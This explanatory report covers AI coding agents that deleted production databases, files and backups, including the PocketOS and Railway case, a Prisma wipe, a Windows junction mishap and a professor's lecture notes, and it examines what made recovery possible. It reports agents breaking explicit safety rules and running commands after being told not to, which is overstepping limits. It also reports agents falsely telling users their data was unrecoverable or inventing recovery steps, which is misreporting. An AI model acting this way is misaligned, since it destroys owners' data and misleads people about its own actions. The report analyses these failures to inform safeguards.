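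According to Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, written before the incident, the last step of a deletion is a recursive delete in ZFS, the program that manages storage on the computer holding the volume. A recursive delete in ZFS removes a volume's snapshots along with the volume.

If an agent empties a table or a software update corrupts some records, the volume survives and its owner can restore an earlier snapshot. Crane therefore goes too far in writing that such backups protect against "zero failure modes that actually matter". Something like this happened on Replit, where the agent damaged the tables but could not reach their history. PocketOS's agent had a token that worked on the storage itself, so it could delete the database and its history together.

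Well before the incident, a Railway customer, tlonny, posted *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* on the company's forum. They often wiped test volumes and worried that they would one day wipe production "only to discover backups are gone too". Another user replied that protecting the backups did not seem possible.

### The 48-hour window and the way around it

Railway already had a soft delete that would have made this deletion easy to reverse, but it applied only in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. According to Abdelwahab's earlier article, when someone deleted a volume there, Railway checked that the person was an administrator and asked for a second proof of identity if the account used one. It then scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later and emailed the administrators. If anyone cancelled during that time, the volume came back.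 Otherwise, Railway destroyed the data when the 48 hours ended.

In the code shown in the article, Railway deletes the volume immediately if a request does not specify the delay or lacks the information that the dashboard normally supplies. This is presumably how Railway handled the agent's request. Abdelwahab confirms that until that week a deletion through the API ran immediately, "with no way to undo it", while the same deletion through the dashboard was delayed by 48 hours.

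He explains that automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out requests without confirmation. That is a reason not to require confirmation from a script, but not a reason to destroy the data immediately. A script that deletes an old test database would work just as well if Railway kept the data for another two days, though this would use some extra storage.

Railway's staff already knew that deletions through the API and the dashboard were handled differently. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the API and asked whether Railway had any copy, "even a block-level snapshot". An employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The employee did not mention the offsite "disaster backups"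 that, according to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps for every customer.

### Saturday without bookings

Within ten minutes of the deletion, Crane wrote on X to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and another employee. By Saturday evening, more than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

In the meantime, PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy. The software worked again, but every booking and new account from the past three months was missing. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment records at Stripe, which processed the payments.

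Stripe was still charging customers who had joined recently, even though their accounts no longer existed in the restored database. Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out, but he wrote that before the newer data was recovered.

### How long the recovery took

Three news reports give durations that measure different things. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that Cooper "got our data restored within 30 minutes". Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that recovery took two days.

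Crane had been waiting 30 hours when he published his post. PocketOS was already running on the old copy by then, so the outage was shorter than that. Cooper confirmed to Leib that the 30 minutes began once Cooper and Crane were in direct contact. Recovering the missing data took two days, from the deletion on Friday afternoon to Sunday, when Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Leib calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", counting from Crane's post instead of the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the announcement with Monday's date, probably because of the time difference.

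If the restoration took half an hour, PocketOS spent most of the two days waiting for someone at Railway who knew about the copy and could order its use. It is hard to say when Cooper understood what had happened. Crane told Leib that Cooper stepped in as soon as he found out, but Crane's post quotes an earlier reply from Cooper on X ("That 1000% shouldn't be possible") and then includes a complaint that Cooper had not responded publicly. The post had drawn more than 6.8 million views by the middle of the following week. The attention may have sped up the recovery, though nobody at Railway has said so.

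### How much came back

Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS is "back up with all their data", and Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as apparently complete. Railway confirmed in an email to Live Science that it had restored the data (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). Crane thanked Railway and has not publicly reported anything missing.

PocketOS probably recovered all or nearly all of its records. Most accounts of a permanent loss date from before the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reproduces, calls the destruction irretrievable. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports "significant data loss".

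Railway has not said when it made the copy, so it is unclear whether the copy included the last hours before the deletion. If it dated from Thursday night, for instance, Friday's bookings would have been missing. Whatever PocketOS's customers had entered since Friday was in the restored old database, and someone presumably had to merge it with the recovered one.

Railway has not said plainly which copy it used either. The most likely source is the disaster backups Abdelwahab describes, which Railway keeps in another location in case a data centre fails. But he also writes that the deletion made PocketOS's own backups "look unavailable in the UI" (the dashboard), which suggests that some of them may have survived. In either case, only Railway's staff could restore the data.

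### The rules the agent broke

Crane had given the agent written safety rules, and he presents its apology as an admission that it broke every one of them. The apology quotes two of the rules. One, written in capitals with a swear word, was never to guess. The other prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them, which did not literally cover a storage volume at a hosting company.

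If the agent's account of what it assumed is right, it broke the rule against guessing. It also ignored the obvious purpose of the rule about git, and noted in its apology that deleting a volume was far worse than the example the rule gave. But the written rules were narrower than the blanket ban on destructive operations that Crane describes later in his post. According to ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, a promotional page for an interview, Crane has since shown the rules and the session log on screen. The log is better evidence than the apology because it records what the agent did as it happened.

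### Crane's case against the vendors, and the case against PocketOS

Crane blames Cursor for advertising protection that did not work. Cursor's documentation described "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from altering or destroying production systems. He also lists earlier failures, including one in December 2025 when the agent ran more commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in that case.

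The Daily WTF replies that Cursor's promise to block unsafe operations covered only its own tools. For other companies' tools, Cursor asked the user to approve each action unless the user had switched approval off. However, the agent seems to have sent the request from an ordinary command line, which is normally one of Cursor's own tools, and this weakens the defence. Crane does not say whether he had let the agent run commands without asking, which would have removed the simplest chance to stop it.

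He considers Railway's failures worse, because they affected every customer who kept live data there. Besides the token and the backups, he objects to the lack of a confirmation step, and wants one that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. The Daily WTF is sceptical, since most cloud providers treat a valid credential as proof that the request is intentional. A text message would probably have saved PocketOS's database, but it would also block every legitimate script that deletes volumes unattended. The 48-hour delay avoids that problem and doesn't depend on anyone reading a message carefully.

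The criticism of PocketOS itself is hard to rebut. It kept a powerful token in a file, had not noticed a documented warning about its backups, and relied on a single company for its live data and all its recent copies. The Daily WTF infers from the three-month-old copy that PocketOS had once made backups outside Railway's system and then stopped. This is plausible, but Crane does not say where the copy came from. The podcast's hosts suspect that nobody at PocketOS had ever tested a recovery. A nightly export stored with another provider would have reduced the loss from three months to a day at most, and PocketOS could have restored its data from that export without Railway's help.

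Crane barely acknowledges this in his post, but he later told Leib that he did not think people fully understood the risks, "because I thought we were protected". He also said he would keep using AI every day.

### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway began delaying deletions through the API by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions in the dashboard, and also delayed the deletion of backups. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms the new grace period. If it had existed on Friday 24 April, Crane could have restored the database himself that afternoon.

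Forty-eight hours is still short for a business that closes at weekends. If an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on a Friday, the window ends at 17:00 on Sunday, before anyone returns to work. The owner also has to know that the window exists. In August 2026, a customer reported that *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, misled by a success message from Railway that did not mention the delay. The customer added that a volume with no service attached does not appear in the dashboard, so its owner can cancel the deletion only by finding the email from Railway.

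The new rule's grace period applies to a deleted volume but not to one that someone has wiped and kept, according to a May 2026 forum reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026). Railway still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers choose a token's permissions. Guardrails, the product named in his title, would not have helped PocketOS. It lets administrators disable certain actions for other team members, but at the time its only two policies concerned access to services from the public internet. Railway's practice of staging changes for review is more relevant. danniel-porto (2026) reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's own agent had replaced a live volume while investigating a crash. Railway's support bot pointed out that the screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded",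 so Railway had never applied them.

Railway also offers a backup outside the volume. Its *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes restoring a PostgreSQL database to a chosen moment from a log kept in a separate storage bucket. Since September 2026, customers and their agents have been able to start such a restore from the command line. According to Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026), the restore creates a new service and leaves the source database as it is, so a mistaken restore does not overwrite anything. Customers have to turn the feature on themselves. In its guide to PostgreSQL backups, Railway also recommends exported copies, which it calls "the layer you control end to end".

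Customers who had read about the PocketOS recovery could easily expect Railway to recover their data too. In May 2026, docrocket-mad lost the tables of a business's live database and asked Railway, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, to check its disaster backups. The reply was that PocketOS had lost a volume, which Railway has safeguards for, whereas this customer had run a valid command inside a database whose volume was intact. But if Railway keeps offsite copies of every volume, one made before the command should still contain the tables. Either Railway reserves those copies for failures of its own infrastructure, or the copy used to restore PocketOS's data was of a kind that exists only after a volume is deleted. docrocket-mad had saved the database's remaining files before restarting anything and was trying to rebuild the tables from PostgreSQL's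 log. In a later thread, *Database Recovery*, Railway's support bot told persone950 that the company does not recover data lost through users' own actions.

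## Later losses in which backups were incomplete, failed or missing

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered their data because their providers had copies that the two customers could not see. No one described a similar recovery in the four incidents reported between July and November 2026. One developer got back most of a website's database, and another apparently lost a project along with its version history. A television company had to re-edit a whole season, and a law professor restored his files from Dropbox.

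The evidence for these losses is weaker than for PocketOS, where the hosting provider confirmed the deletion. Three of the four reports rely mainly on the account of the person who lost the files. In the television case, the broadcaster found that no AI was involved.

Recovery can fail in three ways. There may be no backup, because nobody made one or because the command that destroyed the data also destroyed the backup. The backup may be out of date, so that everything entered after it was made is missing. Or the backup may be impossible to restore, for instance because its files are damaged.

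Suppose a club's membership list grows by ten names a week and is then deleted. If the only backup is twelve weeks old, the club loses 120 names. If there is no backup, or last night's backup won't open, it loses the whole list. Hourly backups would help only with the first problem. To prevent the other two, the club would need to keep a backup elsewhere and test that it can be restored.

### A live database in place of a disposable one

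In July 2026 a developer was using Claude Opus 5 to rework the comparison pages of a personal website. The developer connected the agent directly to the live Supabase database and let it explore the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content on its own. Within ten minutes the agent had wiped the database, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), which retells the developer's Reddit post.

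The site used Prisma, a program that manages a database's structure from code. Each change to the structure, such as a new table, goes into a file called a migration. Running all the migrations in order on an empty database should reproduce the current structure.

The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure and lists the differences. To find out what structure the migrations produce, Prisma runs them in a "shadow database", a scratch database that it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

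Prisma therefore emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated migrations folder. All 22 tables lost their contents, including almost 130 entries about tools, 21 comparison setups, the user accounts, the reviews and the likes. Two tables, BlogPost and ApiKey, disappeared altogether because the old migrations did not include them.

Antipov writes in the headline that the agent confused production with a test environment. The command is also consistent with the agent knowing that the database was live but not that Prisma empties any database it is given as the shadow. A clearer label on the live database would help only if the agent had mistaken it for a test database.

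An approval prompt might not have helped much either. The word "diff" suggests a harmless comparison, and the only sign of danger was the address after the option `--shadow-database-url`. To recognize the danger, the person reviewing the prompt would have had to know what the option does and which database the address belonged to.

Antipov recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default, and confirmation before any command that changes a database's structure. Read-only access would have prevented the deletion, but also the repairs the developer wanted. A separate test database would have let the agent work on those repairs safely.

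The developer could restore most of the information from backups and from data that survived elsewhere. The site still needed an unplanned rebuild, and the developer had to refill the database. Antipov does not list what stayed lost or explain why the backups could not restore everything. They may have been old or missing some tables.

User accounts, reviews and likes were probably the hardest to replace. A site's owner can write a tool's description again, but a visitor's review may exist only in the database. If the ApiKey table held API keys, as its name suggests, losing it mattered less because the owner could issue new ones.

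This account relies on the developer's word, and Antipov cites neither logs nor a comment from Anthropic. But the technical details make it more credible. If Prisma rebuilt the database from old migrations, tables added later would be missing and the others would be empty, which matches the damage the developer described.

### How deleting a test folder can empty a live one

A Windows junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another. Windows follows it automatically, without the click that a shortcut needs, so most programs treat the linked folder as an ordinary one.

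Developers use junctions to avoid copying large folders. Suppose a project keeps 40,000 price files in `C:\project\data`, and its developer wants a test version in `C:\test`. The developer creates a junction at `C:\test\data` that leads to `C:\project\data`. The test version can read every price file as if it had its own set, but there is only one set on the disk.

Deleting `C:\test` can also empty `C:\project\data`. This happens when the program treats the junction as an ordinary folder and deletes the files inside it before removing the folder itself. A program that handles junctions correctly removes only the link and leaves the price files in place.

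SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a similar incident, which reportedly happened in September 2026. The agent was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data. It completed most of its jobs, but while rebuilding a test environment, it treated the junctions there as real folders and followed them into the live files.

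TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer counted 48,218 files deleted in 103 seconds, and identifies the agent as Claude Code. At that average rate of about 470 files a second, even someone who stopped the agent after ten seconds would have lost about 4,700.

Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the developer had told the agent, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". If so, the agent may have been trying to obey, since every path it deleted could have begun with the name of the test folder, as `C:\test\data\prices.csv` does in the example. But the junctions linked the copy to the original, so the agent could delete original files through paths that appeared to be in the copy.

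A safeguard that checked only the path would have failed in the same way. To confine an agent to `C:\test`, a sandbox has to determine where each path actually leads before it allows a deletion. The agent could also have checked for links itself. In the Windows command prompt, `dir` labels junctions, so listing the test folder's contents before deleting it would probably have been enough.

A complete copy of the project would have avoided the problem, because the agent could then have deleted the test folder by any method without affecting the live files. Making the copy would have taken time and disk space.

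### A version history with missing pieces

The project had a version history in Git, but the deletion also corrupted Git's object database and left the history unrecoverable, according to SC Media UK.

Git saves the contents of every file version in its object database, which is in a hidden folder inside the project. It stores identical contents only once. If a file has not changed in 300 saved versions of the project, all 300 refer to the same stored object, and losing that object leaves all 300 incomplete.

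A long history in one folder gives much less protection than it seems to. In this case, the history seems to have survived as a partial copy that nobody could restore, and there was no second copy to repair it from.

Commenters on Reddit criticised the developer for having no remote backup. Regular pushes to a service such as GitHub would have let the developer restore the damaged history, but perhaps not everything else. Developers often leave large data files out of Git, and a project about historical stock options may well have had many. The developer could perhaps have obtained the market data again from its supplier, but could not have recovered any unsaved changes to the code.

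The developer reportedly lost the project's history permanently, and probably much of the project too. But TechRadar notes that the developer has since deleted the Reddit post, and Cross calls the account unverified. Figures as exact as 48,218 files and 103 seconds probably came from a log or from the agent's own report. Readers can't check either source, so they have only the anonymous developer's word for what happened.

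The developer may also have found some files later, though this is less likely than in Gupta's case, because the agent deleted the files, whereas Gemini CLI had moved Gupta's. Recovery software might have retrieved some, but the reports do not mention an attempt. They also do not establish whether the developer had approved the deletion or let the agent run commands without asking.

### The television season and the failed backup

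In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the claim that the production company gave an agent access to the server holding the edited episodes, and that the agent erased the entire project. TV4, the network that shows the series, confirmed a "technical failure" but did not know of any AI involvement.

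Unnamed sources claimed that an AI agent had deleted the season, but TV4 soon rejected the claim. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) reports that the network's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, at first said it was unclear what had happened. TV4 later attributed the deletion to "the human factor" at the production company, Mastiff, and "not AI". *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports the same explanation.

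TV4 explicitly ruled out AI. Without that denial, "the human factor" could have covered an employee who gave an agent too much access, much as Amazon's "user error" covered an engineer whose role gave Kiro overly broad permissions. TV4's investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources, even though the network had an interest in playing down the story. The incident should not count as a deletion by a coding agent unless stronger evidence appears.

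The case is still useful because a backup has to work no matter who deletes the original. Lindqvist said the big problem was that Mastiff's backup "didn't work", but she did not explain how it had failed. The backup program may have stopped running, skipped the editing project or saved files that would not open. A trial restore would probably have exposed any of these faults while the original was still on the server.

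The raw footage survived, so Mastiff could make the season again. But the decisions about which seconds of which recording to use, in what order, and with what sound were stored only in the editing project, so the editors had to make them all again. Grigorev was in a similar position, since he could rebuild his servers from a description but needed a snapshot to recover the students' work. Unlike that work, an episode can be recreated by its editors by hand.

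Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeats Aftonbladet's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost. If the figure was 400 working days, ten editors working in parallel would need 40 working days, or eight weeks, to redo the work. The premiere on 22 November was less than six weeks away when the story broke, and TV4 postponed it to 2027. Nobody has reported any footage as lost, so the lasting harm was the lost labour and the delay.

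### The professor's lecture notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, he found a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted the final version of his autumn 2026 syllabus and all the "top-level" notes from a 2023 class, and that he could not get them back. PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduces the message in Polish.

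He recovered them from Dropbox, a service that stores files online and syncs them with a user's computer. Cross writes that he restored everything through Dropbox's version history, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* also reports the recovery. Neither account mentions any permanent loss.

Claude was therefore wrong about recovery, as Replit's agent had been a year earlier. The mistake is understandable if Claude checked only the computer, since the earlier versions were on Dropbox's servers. But not finding a copy on one computer does not show that none exists, and Claude could have told Baude to check his online storage.

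It is less clear how Claude came to delete the files. Claude wrote that it had checked the page numbers, found one incorrect citation and not edited the notes, so the deletion may have happened during a side task, such as deleting temporary files. "Top-level" suggests that the command matched the files directly inside a folder but not its subfolders, though this is a guess from one phrase in a translated message.

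The permissions are also uncertain. Cross notes that neither the model nor the program it used to access Baude's files is public. Claude evidently had permission to delete files that it only needed to read or edit. If Baude had given it access only to a separate folder containing a copy of the old notes, it could not have deleted the syllabus.

Baude published Claude's message under his own name, as a warning to others. His account of the deletion and recovery is therefore more credible than an anonymous post, but it still comes from the victim and is supported by one message rather than a log of commands. None of the reports includes confirmation from Anthropic.

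The files could be recovered because Dropbox keeps deleted files for a limited time. Synchronisation alone would not have saved them. Claude's message was wrong about recovery, but it alerted him to the loss within hours. A lecturer who opens old notes only when teaching a course again might otherwise have noticed a year later, after the retention period had ended.

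## What decided whether the data came back

As far as anyone has reported, most or all of the data survived somewhere in eight of the ten main cases. The exceptions are the stock-options project and the edited television season. The table includes the television season because its backup failed, although the broadcaster found that no AI was involved.

| Case | What disappeared | Instruction against it | Surviving copy | Who could restore it | Time to recovery | Permanent loss |
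|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies | Yes, a code freeze | Change history at Neon, the database host | The user | Probably two days at most | Unknown; changes since the checkpoint were at risk |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | A folder of test code | None | The original files, elsewhere on the drive | The user | Unknown | None reported |
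| Antigravity, November 2025 | Everything on a D: drive | None known | Most of the work, on another drive | The user | Unknown | Some files; number unknown |
| Kiro and AWS, December 2025 | Reportedly, the environment of a cost-reporting service | Unknown | Unknown | AWS engineers | Reportedly 13 hours | No data reported; hours of service |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Database, nightly snapshots and servers | Yes, to leave production alone | A hidden snapshot at AWS | Only AWS | About a day | Unknown; possibly the last day's homework |
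| PocketOS, April 2026 | Database and its backups | Yes, written safety rules | A hidden copy at Railway; an older copy at PocketOS | Only Railway, for the newer data | About two days | None reported; the last hours are uncertain |
| Personal website, July 2026 | All 22 database tables | None known | Incomplete backups and data kept elsewhere | The developer | Unknown | Some content; amount unknown |
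| Stock-options project, September 2026 | 48,218 files and the Git history | Yes, to change only the copy | None known | Nobody known | No recovery reported | The history and probably much of the project |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 (no agent) | The edited season | Not applicable | Raw footage; the backup failed | Editors, by redoing the work | Premiere moved to 2027 | The original edit |
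| Baude's teaching files, late 2026 | A syllabus and lecture notes | None known | Earlier versions on Dropbox | The user | Unknown | None reported |

In four cases the agent broke an instruction. The owners got their data back in three of these cases and apparently did not in the fourth. An instruction may prevent a deletion, but once the command has run, recovery depends on which copies exist and who can reach them.

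### A copy the command could not reach

The copies survived because the command that deleted the data did not apply to them, even though they were not especially far from the originals. Neon held both the Replit database and its history, AWS held both Grigorev's database and the hidden snapshot, and Tassos had a second drive.

Grigorev's snapshots, PocketOS's volume backups and the options project's Git history all shared a failure domain with the data they protected.

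Even making a backup can be dangerous if the agent has too much access. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook the developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. A backup job needs permission to read the original files and write the copies, but not to delete the originals.

A separate copy may still be incomplete. For the personal website, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records that "most content was later recovered or rebuilt". Rebuilt content, unlike recovered content, is new work and may differ from the original.

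### Enough time to notice

A retention window helps only if someone notices the loss before the window ends. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, describes a case from early 2026. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's general-purpose agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete only temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files, and bypassed the Mac's Trash. Apple's iCloud storage keeps deleted files for 30 days, and Davidov recovered the photos within that time.

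*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where a report made clear when the affected user noticed, 83% had noticed immediately, 10% later, and 8% never. The cases users never noticed were mostly silent thefts of credentials that security researchers reported. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, since people can't report a loss they haven't discovered yet.

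In the better documented cases, the owners noticed the loss within a day or so, and most of the delay came afterwards. A recovery window of a few days therefore gave them enough time, as long as they did not let it pass because they believed nothing could be done.

### Someone able and willing to restore

Grigorev and Crane recovered their recent data only because AWS and Railway held copies that the two customers did not control. Grigorev got help by paying for a better support plan, and Crane by reaching Railway's chief executive.

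Recovery may also depend on who looks into the problem. Railway had told antjanlaban, who deleted a volume through the same API, that the loss was permanent. PocketOS's data was later recovered, so a copy of antjanlaban's volume may also have existed without anyone looking for it. The two cases may differ technically, but Railway has not described a difference.

Lemkin and Baude did not need to persuade anyone to restore their data, because each already used a product with a restore function. Even if AWS or Railway had restored the data just as fast, a customer with such a function would be better off, because they can test it before an emergency.

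### What the users believed

Agents told Lemkin, Gupta and Baude that their data was gone when it was not. As the blogger Vanlightly notes, Lemkin got his data back because he tried the rollback against the agent's advice.

Grigorev and Crane made the opposite mistake of thinking they had backups, and learned otherwise when they needed them. A user in a thread on Answer Overflow, an archive of online discussions, had a similar surprise. After finding several tables in a Supabase database empty, the user opened the backups page and discovered that the free plan did not include backups.

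A user can check a claim that data is gone by trying to restore it, which often takes minutes. Mistakenly relying on a backup is harder to correct, because the owner finds out only after the original is gone.

After an accident, users often can't rely on the agent to tell them what went wrong. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. One of the false accounts included invented recovery steps.

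### How good the accounts are

In six of the ten cases, the main source is the person who lost the data. In the other four (Replit, Kiro, PocketOS and the television season), a company confirmed or disputed at least part of the story. The victim is usually the best source on what disappeared, but may not know why it disappeared or what the provider still holds.

A figure from one party can later be repeated as fact. The count of 1,206 executives came from Replit's agent. *SNARE* (2026), a paper on agents that exceed their instructions, lists the incident in its references as "destroying 1,206 executive records". The entry does not mention that Lemkin got the records back.

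In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to check 253 incident records against the most detailed source the agents could open. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model name. Two records, including the television story, conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. This suggests that published summaries often contain wrong details but seldom describe invented incidents. However, the most detailed source was sometimes the victim's own account, so a confirmed record can still depend on one person's word.

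Reports also tend to leave out later recovery. DeepakNess's *Claude Code wiped entire production database* quotes Grigorev's announcement on X, which lists the lost coursework and the missing snapshots and points readers to a full timeline. It does not mention that AWS had restored the data, though AWS had probably done so by then. Someone who read only the post would conclude that the coursework was lost.

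### The deletions nobody reports

A developer who undoes an agent's mistake in two minutes has little reason to write about it, and harmless deletions get even less attention. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team of three developers who had turned off command approvals while their computers held credentials for production databases. Two agents deleted tables in production. In both cases, the tables were temporary ones that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so the company lost nothing and did not record a security incident. An agent with the same access could have destroyed customer data during another task.

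Permanent losses can be heavily overrepresented in public evidence if users report them more often than recoveries. Suppose agents make 1,000 unwanted deletions, of which users quickly undo 900 and never recover the other 100. If users publish 1% of the recoveries and half of the permanent losses, the public sees 9 recoveries and 50 losses. Permanent losses then make up about 85% of the published cases, compared with 10% of all the deletions.

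These percentages are invented. Some losses also stay hidden, perhaps because companies prefer not to disclose them. The Kiro outage became public two months later, and only because employees spoke to a newspaper. Dramatic losses are probably still more likely to become public, but nobody knows how much more likely.

The ten cases in the table are also biased, because a case is easier to document when the provider investigates and replies. The table may therefore over-represent cases in which the provider found a copy of the data.

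### Four attempts at a count

Only Zhong and colleagues give figures for recovery. They studied 290 reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

The 207 reports examined included 158 incidents with confirmed harm and 49 demonstrations of an attack. Among those where recoverability could be judged, 23% involved a total loss and 17% a partial one. Another 29% needed substantial effort to recover, for instance from backups, and 31% were easy to reverse, for instance with Git.

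The figures cover overwritten files and leaked passwords as well as deletions, so they don't show that 40% of agents' deletions are permanent. No backup can make a leaked password secret again. The figures also depend on what the user knew when writing the report. Gupta's first post, for example, would count as a loss of nearly all his files, but his later comment would count as a recovery.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) screened 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures. People then reviewed the 789 selected issues and confirmed 547 failures, including 134 destructive operations and 170 cases of data loss. These counts overlap because an incident could fall into several categories.

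Of the 16,586 issues, 547 (3.3%) described a confirmed failure. This is not the share of sessions that failed, because sessions in which everything worked would rarely produce an issue. The study's severity ratings don't give a recovery rate either, because the 326 incidents rated high or critical include both irreversible losses and severe ones that people could repair by hand.

Wang and colleagues cover a wider range of agents and look for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 that harmed someone outside a test or demonstration, 32 involved data loss, more than any other kind of harm. In their main catalogue, incidents with no attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026.

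More people were using agents, and journalists and researchers were paying more attention, so the increase does not show that agents became more dangerous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 records from 17 kinds of source, after merging duplicates, but found too little information on reversibility to analyse it. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm, and most of the rest were demonstrations or disclosed vulnerabilities. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises the share involving harm to 40%, so it depends heavily on who publishes. The researchers, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn that their counts can't give a failure rate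 and note that "controls that hold are seldom reported".

### The missing denominator

To calculate how often agents destroy data, researchers would need to know how many sessions ended without harm. Anthropic has published something close to this. It used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls sampled from its public API, and judged 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, irreversible. But its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is usually what the user wants.

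The sample consists of individual calls, so it can't show what share of sessions included an irreversible action. Some of the calls may have been simulated, and Claude could not always see the systems they acted on. For example, a request to delete a Railway volume took effect immediately in April 2026, but a few days later the same request could be reversed for 48 hours, and the call itself might not show the difference. Still, the 0.8% figure suggests that irreversible actions are a small share of what agents do, at least among Anthropic's customers in early 2026.

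### Which conclusions hold

The public evidence is good enough to show that a particular design can fail in a particular way, because one well-documented case is enough for that. Readers can often check the mechanism without relying on the victim. Railway's and AWS's documentation supports the accounts of how the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club backups disappeared. The developer who lost 22 tables is anonymous, but Prisma confirms that its tool behaves as the developer's account implies, and does so without a prompt.

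Wang and colleagues reconstructed the Replit incident offline and found that current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions when the app's tests used the live database. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the records survived all 15 sessions. The rate of about one half applies only to the reconstructed task and does not estimate how often Replit's customers lost data.

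Data can be recovered only if a copy still exists, the copy is usable, and someone can restore it. A larger sample would not change these three conditions. The cases show how each one fails in practice.

The evidence can't show how often agents destroy data, what share of it owners recover, or whether one company's agent is safer than another's. A product with many users and a public issue tracker will produce many reports even if it rarely fails.

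*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that sparse evidence about how common such failures are does not settle how urgent it is to protect an exposed production system. That is right for simple precautions, such as keeping a production token out of an agent's reach, but a company deciding whether to pay for a second hosting provider needs some idea of the odds. It can estimate them better from its own logs than from public reports, because it can count how many sessions deleted something in production and how many of those deletions someone had to reverse.

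## Whether the stakes came from the environment or from the model

Such a company needs to know both the likelihood of a destructive action, which is how often an agent takes one, and its severity, which is how much the owner loses when it does. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a database table once in 1,000 sessions, and a company runs 5,000 sessions a year. It should expect about five deletions a year. If staff can undo each one in an hour, they will spend about five hours a year on recovery. If the first deletion permanently erases every customer record, the company may not survive.

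A model's developer can make destructive actions less likely through training. Their severity depends mostly on the environment, meaning what the agent's permissions let it reach and which copies of the data are beyond its reach. The cases support this division, except that the agent's choices also affect severity by determining how much it destroys, up to the limit set by the environment.

### The same mistake in different environments

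Suppose an agent deletes an online shop's orders at 16:00 because it mistakes them for test data. The error is the same in every row below, and only the permissions and backups change.

| Environment | What staff can do | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's credentials work only on a test database | Recreate the test data | No real orders |
| The agent can reach live orders, but not the log of changes | Restore the state at 15:59 | A minute of orders, and the time the restore takes |
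| The agent can reach live orders, but not last night's 02:00 export | Restore the export | 14 hours of orders |
| The agent can reach live orders and every backup | Nothing | All orders |

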